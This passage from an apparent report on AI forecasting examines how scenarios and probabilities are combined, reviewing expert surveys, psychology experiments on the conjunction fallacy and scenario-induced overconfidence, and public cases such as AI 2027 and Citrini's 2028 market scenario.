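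These arguments don't rule out using scenarios and probabilities together. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of the words "plausibility" and "probability" in English and in the field. They found that treating the two as alternatives had even shaped how people distinguished schools of scenario planning. They tentatively proposed a wider range of combinations instead, but tested none of them. Organisations that write about AI have since tried several.

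### AI scenarios with no numbers

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios. In the first, AI progress stalls at roughly the level of late 2025. In the others it slows, continues at its recent speed, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people in most or all abilities. The nine specialists interviewed for the paper disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to discount any of the scenarios, and deliberately gave them no probabilities.

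Leaving the scenarios without probabilities reflects the state of the evidence, but it gives a government little help in deciding how much to spend on preparing for each one. A reader who treats the four scenarios as equally likely will give a stall a 25% chance, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues never proposed. If they had split the fastest scenario in two, the same reader would have given a stall a 20% chance, without learning anything new about AI.

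Scenarios without numbers are also harder to revise. The paper used evidence up to October 2025. METR, a research group, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long they would take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was an hour and a half on 20 April 2026 and more than three hours on 8 May, after a single new model. Anyone who had given a stall in AI progress a 15% chance could have cut it to 5% that week, but it is much less clear how to revise a scenario described only as "plausible".

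The British government's scenarios raise a different difficulty because they can overlap. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* presents five futures and warns that the real one may contain elements of all of them, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. A forecaster could still ask which of the five the world will resemble most, since even a mixed future has a closest match.

### Asking experts how fast AI will progress

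The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has used this closest-match approach. Since June 2025 it has run a monthly survey of more than 300 AI specialists, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 *superforecasters* (people among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

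The survey had not asked for that. The question, which *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) quotes, was what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the answer isn't a probability. Suppose two experts reason like this:

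- Anna thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she expects 10% to say so anyway. Her best estimate of the share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%.
- Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance of rapid progress, but he trusts the panel less. He expects 60% to recognise it if it happens and 20% to see it if it doesn't. His best estimate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, also 24%.

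Anna and Ben give the same answer, although Anna thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as Ben does. The institute corrected its wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. It had a good reason to ask such an unusual question, because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score everyone's answers. But at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, so nobody knows exactly what the 23% measures.

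A later survey asked more directly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people between October 2025 and February 2026 how likely it was that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match for AI's abilities in 2030. The three groups below gave these average probabilities:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
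| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

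The averages conceal wide disagreement. Among AI specialists, the middle half of the estimates for slow progress ran from 16.5% to 60%. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, and the analysis included 121 of those. The institute's monthly survey showed a similar spread. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Anyone who quotes the 14% should therefore quote the spread as well.

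The closest-match wording assigns every possible future to one of the three scenarios, so "slow" includes a world in which AI barely improves. The critic who found the flaw in the monthly survey complained that even its slow scenario was very ambitious. Progress during 2026 has weakened that complaint, at least for software, but it is still a mistake to read 39% as the chance of the slow scenario itself, because the figure covers every future closer to that scenario than to the other two.

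### Probabilities within a scenario

The surveys are more useful when they ask what would follow from each scenario. Economists' overall forecast was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year in the five years to 2030, but they expected 3.3% a year if progress was rapid. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance, so the extra 0.8 percentage points adds only about a tenth of a point to the overall forecast. A finance minister who saw only the 2.5% could hardly tell that economists expected rapid progress to raise growth.

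Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. Most of that disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same probabilities for the three scenarios. That is a good reason to spend less time on the likelihood of scenarios and more on their consequences.

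Scenarios can serve as conditions for forecasts about many subjects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress.

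Such pairs of numbers don't isolate the effect of speeding AI up. Rapid progress is probably more likely if governments regulate AI lightly, and light regulation could itself raise the risk of catastrophe, so differences like this may explain some of the gap between 2% and 10%. The health ministry would have the same problem if it asked how long patients would wait for scans in Toll Road and in Single Track, because the two futures differ in more than their software.

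Metaculus, a forecasting website, and FLI, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, used scenarios more loosely. They wrote four scenarios set in 2030, then asked a workshop of about 20 people separate forecasting questions. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned that the results weren't authoritative. This approach suits the ministry's group if it can't agree on regions. The group could leave its four stories without probabilities and still estimate the chance that regulators will approve unsupervised reading by 2029.

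### Whether to plan around the numbers

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that officials use forecasts to structure scenarios and don't debate precise probabilities. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the researchers think governments should treat very capable AI in the same way. They want planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those that nobody has prepared for, and to avoid settling on comfortable futures that seem probable. Language models did most of the drafting under the researchers' direction, and the team found and corrected invented and incorrect citations in the drafts. Those errors are a reason to take figures from the original surveys, but they don't count against the advice.

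Planners shouldn't wait for experts to agree, but following this advice doesn't remove probability from planning, because somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue. They call a long stagnation plausible but don't develop it as a scenario. That may be a sensible use of their time, but in practice they have given stagnation a small weight without stating one. Their call for forecasts that show how a decision would change the outcome is an argument for better probabilities, because an official told only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether acting would make it less likely.

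Probabilities affect the case for only some of the measures in the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for European decision-makers. In August 2026 the institute gave a plateau in AI's abilities a 5% chance over the next three years, continued progress 50% and accelerated progress 45%. It describes these as regions, one of which will most closely match what happens. Of the guide's 33 measures, 20 are worth taking in all three regions, so their inclusion doesn't depend on the percentages. Eight make sense if progress continues or accelerates, which the institute considers 95% likely. Only five, such as emergency plans for mass job losses, depend on the 45% chance of accelerated progress, so these are the measures for which the figures are worth debating.

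That 45% is not directly comparable with the economists' 14%, because the scenarios differ. The appliedAI Institute's accelerated region requires gains that build on one another, with highly capable general systems becoming a possibility. The economists' rapid scenario requires AI to surpass people at most tasks by the end of 2030, at no greater cost. The estimates also date from different times, and such estimates become outdated quickly. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's impact on society by 2040 and repeated the question nine months later, the average superforecaster's answer had risen from 7.5 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale, and experts' answers had risen too.

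The ministry should therefore assign probabilities to the regions rather than to its four stories. As with plausibility, group members should write down their estimates before discussing them. The director should see the full spread of estimates, along with the date and the definitions of "fast" and "few". If the estimates for Toll Road run from 10% to 35%, the director need only ask whether the ministry would sign a different contract at 10% than at 35%. If it wouldn't, the group can stop arguing about Toll Road's probability.

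## How reading scenarios changes people's estimates

The estimates that reach the ministry's director come from people who have spent days working on four scenarios for 2032. A scenario that describes an event tends to make people think the event is more likely, even when it contains no new evidence. Planners often assume that writing several contrasting scenarios solves this problem, and psychologists have tested that assumption too.

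### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. By the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events.

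Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. They also found it among 245 Canadian students. Half estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year, and their average estimate was 3.1%.

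The invasion of Poland gives a reason for the break in relations, and people seem to judge an event partly by how well they can explain it. In another test, students read about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked what the police might find out about him. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the possibility included a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not something people would have thought of anyway. Scenario writers look for causes of this kind. In Toll Road, for example, only two companies can afford to collect enough patients' images.

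The most famous version of the experiment is about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", including doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability. Hearing "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist" could explain this result, but not the Istanbul one, because each forecaster there saw only one version. It also can't explain how 125 students bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up, and 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green, even though the shorter sequence must come up whenever the longer one does.

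These experiments show that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, but not which one. The students who read only about a flood may have forgotten that California has earthquakes. If so, 2.2% was too low, and the longer description reminded the other students of a real danger. A scenario that points out something people have overlooked should raise their estimates. If Toll Road persuades a reader that its particular story has a 25% chance, that reader should give its whole region at least 25%.

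### Imagining an event and splitting it up

Simply picturing an event can have a similar effect. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports that explaining how an event could happen also makes people more convinced that it will.

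But people may resist the effect when they dislike the future described. Newby-Clark and colleagues had 78 students each write a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario about finishing a coursework assignment, then predict when they would actually finish. Those who wrote a worst case were just as optimistic as the others. Nobody expected to miss the deadline, but 20% of those the researchers could follow up did. Students rated the plausibility of their own worst-case scenarios at 4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for realistic ones. In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted how long someone else would take. So writing a scenario in which its own software project runs late may not be enough to make a ministry correct its timetable.

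Estimates also rise when people divide an event into parts and judge each part separately, which psychologists call *unpacking*. Suppose the director thinks there is a 15% chance that the new diagnostic system will fail badly by 2032. A colleague then asks separately about failure caused by a cyberattack, a bankrupt supplier, a ban by regulators and a strike by radiologists, and the director answers 8%, 7%, 6% and 5%. If no two of these could happen together, the total would be 26%, even though the list leaves out other causes. The specific questions remind the director of dangers that the general question didn't bring to mind.

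In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017) asked professional observers of world politics how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been to end peacefully and how likely it had been to end in more violence. The two estimates added up to little more than 100%. But when the experts judged several kinds of violent ending separately, such as fighting confined to Cuba and fighting that spread beyond it, the total rose well above 100%. Experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have gone another way.

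Unpacking can distort estimates even if every scenario in a set is sensible. Three of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios describe faster AI progress, so a reader who estimates each one separately may give faster progress a higher total than someone who answers a single question about it. A group can catch this by checking that its estimates add up to 100%, but the check doesn't show which ones are too high. If everyone scales all the estimates down in proportion, the outcome with the most scenarios still gets too large a share.

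### Do several scenarios make people less overconfident?

People who estimate a range for an uncertain quantity usually make it too narrow. When they are 90% sure that the answer lies between two figures, it may still fall outside them a third of the time. In principle, contrasting scenarios should help, because each one gives a reason why the answer might be higher or lower than expected.

Paul Schoemaker tested the effect of scenarios in 1993 with MBA students, who chose strategic issues they knew about and estimated quantities such as profit margins and market shares. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges around their forecasts. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, seemed to find the opposite. Their 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast a quantity such as the murder rate in Chicago or the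 world's population over the next fifty years. Those who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make people less confident than reading one.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) tested working experts in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They point out that Schoemaker, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek, had no control group. Schoemaker's students might have widened their ranges simply because he asked them the same question twice. His students also knew more about their subjects than the psychology undergraduates in Kuhn and Sniezek's study knew about murder in Chicago. Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that, across the research, people's confidence fell when they wrote their own scenarios and rose when researchers gave them scenarios to read.

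The two studies also measured different things. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main result concerned how confident people said they were. Someone can feel surer after reading a scenario, because the subject now makes more sense, and still give a wider range. Kuhn and Sniezek deliberately measured confidence and uncertainty separately, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected people's uncertainty about the figures but didn't reduce their confidence.

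Schoemaker's students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, but they didn't become more accurate. A wider range is an improvement only if it contains the right answer more often, so the result is weaker evidence for scenarios than it first appears. Writing scenarios is probably more useful than reading them.

### An experiment with phones and tablets

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports an experiment that used invented data, which made it possible to measure accuracy exactly. In the experiment, 68 business students on a forecasting course in Turkey saw graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks. Average demand for every product was 125 units throughout, with random variation around it, so the best forecast for the following week was always 125, though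 the students didn't know this.

One group saw only the graphs. A second group also read two mild scenarios for each product, one optimistic and one pessimistic. In one pair, a well-designed phone might sell slightly better because of the economy, or a dispute with a supplier might interrupt production. A third group read similar pairs in much stronger language. For each product, the students forecast demand, stated how likely demand was to fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. They could make 750 units in total.

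| Group | Students | Average forecast error (units) | Average chance of not running out | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 23 | 16.88 | 44.9% | 665.2 |
| Mild scenarios | 23 | 24.27 | 42.2% | 628.4 |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.37 | 42.6% | 642.9 |

Forecast errors were about 40% larger in the groups that read scenarios. The small difference between mild and strong scenarios wasn't statistically significant. A standard forecasting program had an average error of 10.67 on the same graphs. The students who read scenarios also made worse production decisions. When the researchers replaced everyone's forecasts with the program's and used up all the spare capacity, the differences between the groups' decisions were no longer significant, so the poorer forecasts seem to have caused most of the difference.

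The scenarios didn't improve estimates of spread either. A student who forecast 140 units and was 80% sure of being within 5% saw an 80% chance that demand would fall between 133 and 147. That implies a standard deviation (how far demand typically strays from its average) of about 5.5 units. The true figure was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the others, but in all three groups the students' answers implied only about 5 or 6 units for both kinds of product.

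Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal think the students paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the last point on the graph and ignored the other. As they see it, the optimistic scenario explained a recent rise in demand, and the supplier dispute explained a recent fall. People who extend a graph by eye already give the latest point too much weight. For the steadier products, forecasts were about 1.1 units higher for each unit by which the last week's demand exceeded the average when students had no scenarios, and about 1.5 units higher when they had them.

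This explanation fits the figures, but it is an inference, because the researchers didn't ask the students which scenario they had used. The experiment also put scenarios at a disadvantage, because the researchers generated demand without reference to the supplier dispute or the economy. A student who took the scenarios seriously could only lose accuracy, whereas in a real company a supplier dispute would often be worth knowing about. The result for spread is harder to dismiss, since two conflicting stories about a product gave students a good reason to expect more variation, but they expected hardly any more.

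Afterwards, the students who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts. Planners who judge scenarios by readers' ratings would have concluded that the scenarios had helped.

### From next week's sales to the next decade

The size of the error in the Turkish experiment is weak evidence about forecasts of AI, because predicting next week's demand for a phone is very different from answering a ten-year question about technology. A student can estimate the average of a graph by eye, but nobody has twenty comparable decades of AI progress to average. In technology, the latest figure is also often part of a real trend, as it probably was when METR's record for software tasks jumped in May 2026.

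The temptation to favour the scenario that matches the latest news probably carries over, though. Someone who abandons a fast scenario after one disappointing model, or a slow one after one impressive demonstration, may be making the students' mistake. If the products had been real, the students would have learned the outcome the next week, but someone forecasting 2036 has to wait ten years. The conjunction fallacy carries over more directly, because it doesn't depend on a graph and professional forecasters have committed it on questions about world politics.

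Evidence from adults forecasting real events is more encouraging about scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters with university degrees to about 45 minutes of scenario or probability training, or to no training, and scored them on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. Scenario training taught people to come up with more possible futures, but also to avoid overpredicting change and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

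Forecasters with scenario training were more accurate overall than those with none, and forecasters with probability training were more accurate still. Among people working alone, the average error in a question's first week was 0.41 with scenario training, 0.40 with probability training and 0.44 with no training, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Scenario training gave them no advantage in the middle weeks. The researchers dropped scenario training the following year and kept the probability training.

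This is evidence for teaching people to think of several futures and check their arithmetic, but weaker evidence for giving them finished scenarios. The questions also stayed open for only about three months on average. Longer forecasts are harder to test, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions made up to 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. If AI specialists can't beat well-informed outsiders on questions about next year, that is a reason to be cautious about their estimates for 2036, whether or not they have used scenarios.

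### Collecting estimates from people who read scenarios

Anyone who asks readers for probabilities can reduce some of these errors by changing the questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Many students committed the conjunction fallacy by making the second figure larger. Small changes in wording helped a great deal:

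| How the researchers asked | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages, with no other question | 65% |
| Percentages, after asking how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after asking how many were over 55 | 11% |

The ministry could do the same by asking people to imagine 100 possible versions of 2032. In how many does AI read more than half of routine scans alone? In how many are there three suppliers or fewer? In how many are both true? People should answer before they read any of the stories, and again afterwards. The difference shows how much the stories changed their estimates, though some of it may come from answering twice, as it may have for Schoemaker's students. If enough people take part, half can read an ordinary briefing with the same facts instead of the stories, and the ministry can compare the two groups.

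Comparing contrasting scenarios helps a group discuss what to do, because it shows which choices depend on the future. But it distorts readers' estimates of what would happen in any one scenario. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, although it should have made no difference under that assumption. The ministry should therefore ask one group how long patients would wait in Toll Road before they read Motorway, and have a different group start with Motorway. Then it can show everyone the full set.

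The stories should also be about equally long and explain their causes in equal detail. If Toll Road has named companies and a clear reason for each price rise, while Country Lanes is a paragraph about modest tools, readers will probably find Toll Road more likely just because of how it is written. To stop readers from ignoring the story that conflicts with the latest news, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal suggest appointing a devil's advocate or having separate groups work from the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, though they tested neither idea. People from another department may be better judges of the ministry's own timetable, since in the coursework experiments people paid more attention to bad outcomes when the project belonged to someone else.

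Finally, each reader should write down a reason for any change in their estimates. Someone who raises the number of futures with few suppliers from 50 to 65 might have learned from Toll Road that approval takes three years, a fact the rest of the group can check. Someone who can't name anything new in the story should go back to 50.

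## Why people trust a scenario, and when they should

The people who wrote the ministry's stories can trace a change of mind to a fact they looked up together. A health minister who receives the finished stories in a folder took no part in that work, but still has to decide how far to rely on them. Several kinds of trust affect the decision:

- *Trust in the authors*: the director of diagnostic services knows the subject and has been honest with the minister before.
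- *Trust in the process*: the group brought in outsiders and kept a record of what it dropped and why.
- *Trust in the story*: Toll Road makes sense, and the price rise is the kind of thing companies do.
- *Trust among participants*: the hospital buyers, radiologists and officials who wrote the stories came to rely on one another. This gives the minister no reason to believe Toll Road, but it may decide whether those people cooperate later.

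A minister can easily have one kind of trust in a scenario without the others. For example, a respected expert can publish a careless story, or four scenarios from a careful process can be too dull for anyone to finish reading.

### What a reader can't check

A reader in 2027 can't check a scenario about 2032 against the real 2032. Scenarios are meant to be provocative and useful rather than true, so Selin (2006), in *Trust and the illusive force of scenarios*, argued that judging one is a matter of trust and credibility. To understand how scenarios get people to act or change their view of the world when the usual tests don't apply, Selin examined how people make them, who takes part and what they produce. Selin concluded that scenarios carry values that depend on the circumstances of their making.

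For example, hospital buyers wrote much of Toll Road, so its climax is the price rise. A group of patients might have ended the story in 2031, with the waiting lists almost gone.

NanoFutures, the American nanotechnology project, tried to earn credibility through its process. Selin describes how the team wrote ten short technical descriptions of future products, such as a chip that feeds information into the brain while its owner rests. Scientists and engineers then judged whether each product was feasible. They also suggested search terms, which colleagues ran through 4,700 publications to see whether anyone was working on the idea. Finally, they drew up a dated roadmap of the research still needed. The team deliberately left social consequences out of the descriptions so that members of the public could raise their own concerns. But Selin admitted that describing the future as a set of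 products still implies a market view of it.

Scientists were hard to recruit to vet the scenarios. A mass mailing and hand-delivered descriptions got little response, and most of those who eventually came already knew the research centre or had worked with science policy. Vetting by scientists is a good reason to trust scenarios a little more, but a weaker one when the scientists were already sympathetic to the project.

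Selin's argument holds for a scenario as a whole but is too strong for its parts. The minister can't check whether two companies will raise their prices by half, but can check how long approval takes and whether any company now holds a large collection of scans. The minister therefore needs to rely on trust only for the claims that can't be checked.

### Why people accept a forecast

Psychologists have studied the narrower question of whether scenarios make people more willing to take a forecaster's advice. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave people past figures and a model's forecast, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Participants then made their own forecasts, individually and in groups that had to agree. They gave a single figure, a best case, a worst case and the probability of a surprise.

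In a later chapter in *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2023) reviewed the research and ran an experiment that varied how extreme the scenarios were and whether their tone was hopeful or gloomy. They found that giving forecasters scenarios had mixed value, because it made people more willing to accept the model's single figure but could also lead them to underestimate the uncertainty around it.

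Accepting the model's forecast is an improvement if the model forecasts better than the person, as it often does. In the phone and tablet experiment, students' forecasts got worse when they read scenarios, and these students never saw the program's more accurate forecasts. A scenario may help more when people read it alongside a sound forecast, because it gives them a reason not to change the forecast. But it would presumably also make them more willing to accept a bad one.

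Distrust can also make a forecast worse. *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2013) reports two experiments in which a computer system gave people a range for a future figure and let them change it. People who didn't trust the system tended to narrow its ranges, which made them less accurate. Suppose a program is 90% sure that a hospital will need between 100 and 150 scans a day, and a sceptical manager narrows this to between 115 and 135. If the program was right about the uncertainty and the likely figures form a bell curve, the manager's range has only about a 50% chance of containing the true figure.

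People said they trusted the ranges more when the system explained them, and also when it labelled the two ends "best case" and "worst case". Those labels gave no information about the quality of the forecast, so an author who uses them in place of "low estimate" and "high estimate" may gain trust without making the forecast any more reliable.

Past accuracy is a better reason for trust. *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from a source whose earlier forecasts had been accurate. Most scenario writers have no such record, because nobody can score scenarios for accuracy. They could publish a few short-range forecasts with their scenarios, so that readers can see after a year how good the writers' judgement was.

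### Trust inside the group and outside it

Chermack and colleagues cite earlier research which found that scenario planning increases trust between participants. That is plausible, since people who spend days on a shared problem usually get to know one another's worries. According to i2Insights' guide *Participatory scenario planning*, involving people with different views may also make the recommendations more legitimate and win them more support. These benefits matter most in disputes over land or water, where a plan fails if the people affected refuse to follow it.

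They don't make the scenarios more accurate, though. A group whose members like one another may become reluctant to criticise a colleague's favourite story. People outside the group also don't come to share its trust just by reading the document. NASA's leaders, for example, had no part in writing the scenarios they rejected.

The 24 Australian companies that Wade and colleagues studied, from six sectors exposed to climate change, have the opposite problem because they write mainly for outsiders. Wade and colleagues judged the companies' public reports on qualities such as plausibility, transparency and internal consistency, and added comparability because investors need to compare companies. Only some companies could point to a definite change in their investments, business model or handling of risk. Australian rules had let each company choose its own method, and some relied on consultants,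 so the companies may not have learned much from the exercise either.

Suppose two mining companies announce that their strategies survive "a high-warming scenario". One tested its strategy against 3°C and the other against more than 4°C, but neither gives the figure. An investor can't tell which company chose the harder test and so can't reward it, which gives that company less reason to choose a hard test the next year. In time the investor will probably discount both reports. This loss of trust is likely, but it is an inference, because Wade and colleagues studied reports rather than investors.

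One proposal is for managers to answer six questions about a scenario exercise, covering its purpose, audience, methods, assumptions, how much to quantify and how it will affect decisions. The Australian government has since finalised national guidance on climate scenarios. SLR Consulting welcomed the guidance in *Key strengths and gaps in Australia’s National Climate Scenario Guidance* (2026), after a first year of compulsory reporting in which auditors had often contradicted one another.

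### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* reached far more people than a company's climate report. Kokotajlo, its lead author, had credibility because he had left OpenAI over safety concerns and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. His 2021 story about the years to 2026 had also given him a reputation for foresight. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, recommended *AI 2027*, and in May 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

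The sharpest criticism concerned the forecasts behind the story. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the two models used to estimate when AI would match the best programmers. One model was based on the length of tasks AI could complete, and in one version of it each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about 4, and the total never exceeds 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50 months, however many doublings there are. AI would therefore be able to complete tasks of unlimited length in a little over four years. That date would be the same whether AI could manage an hour's work today or only a few seconds' worth.

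The forecast is weak because it hardly depends on a measurement of what AI can do now, so a reader who assumed the trend line came mostly from data would have trusted it too much. Unlimited task length isn't absurd in itself, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have no obvious limit on the length of its tasks.

Kokotajlo's co-authors replied in public, accepted some of the corrections and changed the model. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which put full automation of coding a few years later than the old one had. These revisions are a reason to trust the authors more and the original date less. Critics such as titotal could find the faults only because the authors had published the models. But corrections rarely reach everyone who read the original, and a politician who read the story in spring 2025 may never have heard of the new date.

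Other readers objected that a vivid story about a race between America and China could help start such a race. That objection would hold even if every model behind the story were sound.

### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, which sells investment research, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, worked on it with Alap Shah. eFinancialCareers describes Shah as an AI entrepreneur and investor (*Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*).

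Citrini (2026) called its piece a thought exercise in the subtitle and wrote in bold in the preface, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." According to The Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years*, Citrini also wrote that it was confident some of what it described would not happen. The preface didn't give the scenario a probability. A summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a podcast interview recorded after the market fell, gives a probability of 10–15%.

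The rest of the text undermined the label. Citrini crossed out the real date, replaced it with 30 June 2028 and wrote a memo looking back on a disaster. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. AI agents replace office workers, who spend less, so companies sell less and cut costs by buying more AI. Loans to software companies go bad, and well-paid people begin to struggle with their mortgages. The memo includes invented headlines about real companies, attributed to real news organisations such as Bloomberg and Reuters.

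American shares fell the next day, with the Dow Jones index down 1.66% and the S&P 500 down 1.04%, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil*. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Doomsday Report Lays Bare Wall Street's Deep Anxiety About AI Future*, reported that the post had helped trigger the Dow's 800-point drop. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

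Newsquawk (2026) lists two other possible causes in its report on the day's trading. President Trump had raised his new temporary tariffs from 10% to 15% over the weekend, and Anthropic announced that its model Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many large organisations still use on IBM's machines. IBM's shares fell 13.1%. The Dow averages the share prices of only 30 companies, including IBM, so part of the index's fall had little to do with Citrini.

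The timing also suggests that the post did not cause the whole fall. It had been online for about 19 hours when the market opened, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and even rose briefly, according to *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), a broker's note written that day. Investors had been selling shares in companies that AI might threaten since Anthropic released a set of business plugins on 30 January, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026). Ten days before the post, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on similar fears (Fortune, 2026), which was more than it fell after the post.

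The evidence is better for particular companies. In a discussion of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on the forum LessWrong, a reader listed that day's falls among companies that Citrini had mentioned:

| | Change on 23 February | Compared with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | −7.20% | −6.16 points |
| DoorDash | −6.60% | −5.56 points |
| Mastercard | −5.77% | −4.73 points |
| S&P 500 | −1.04% | – |

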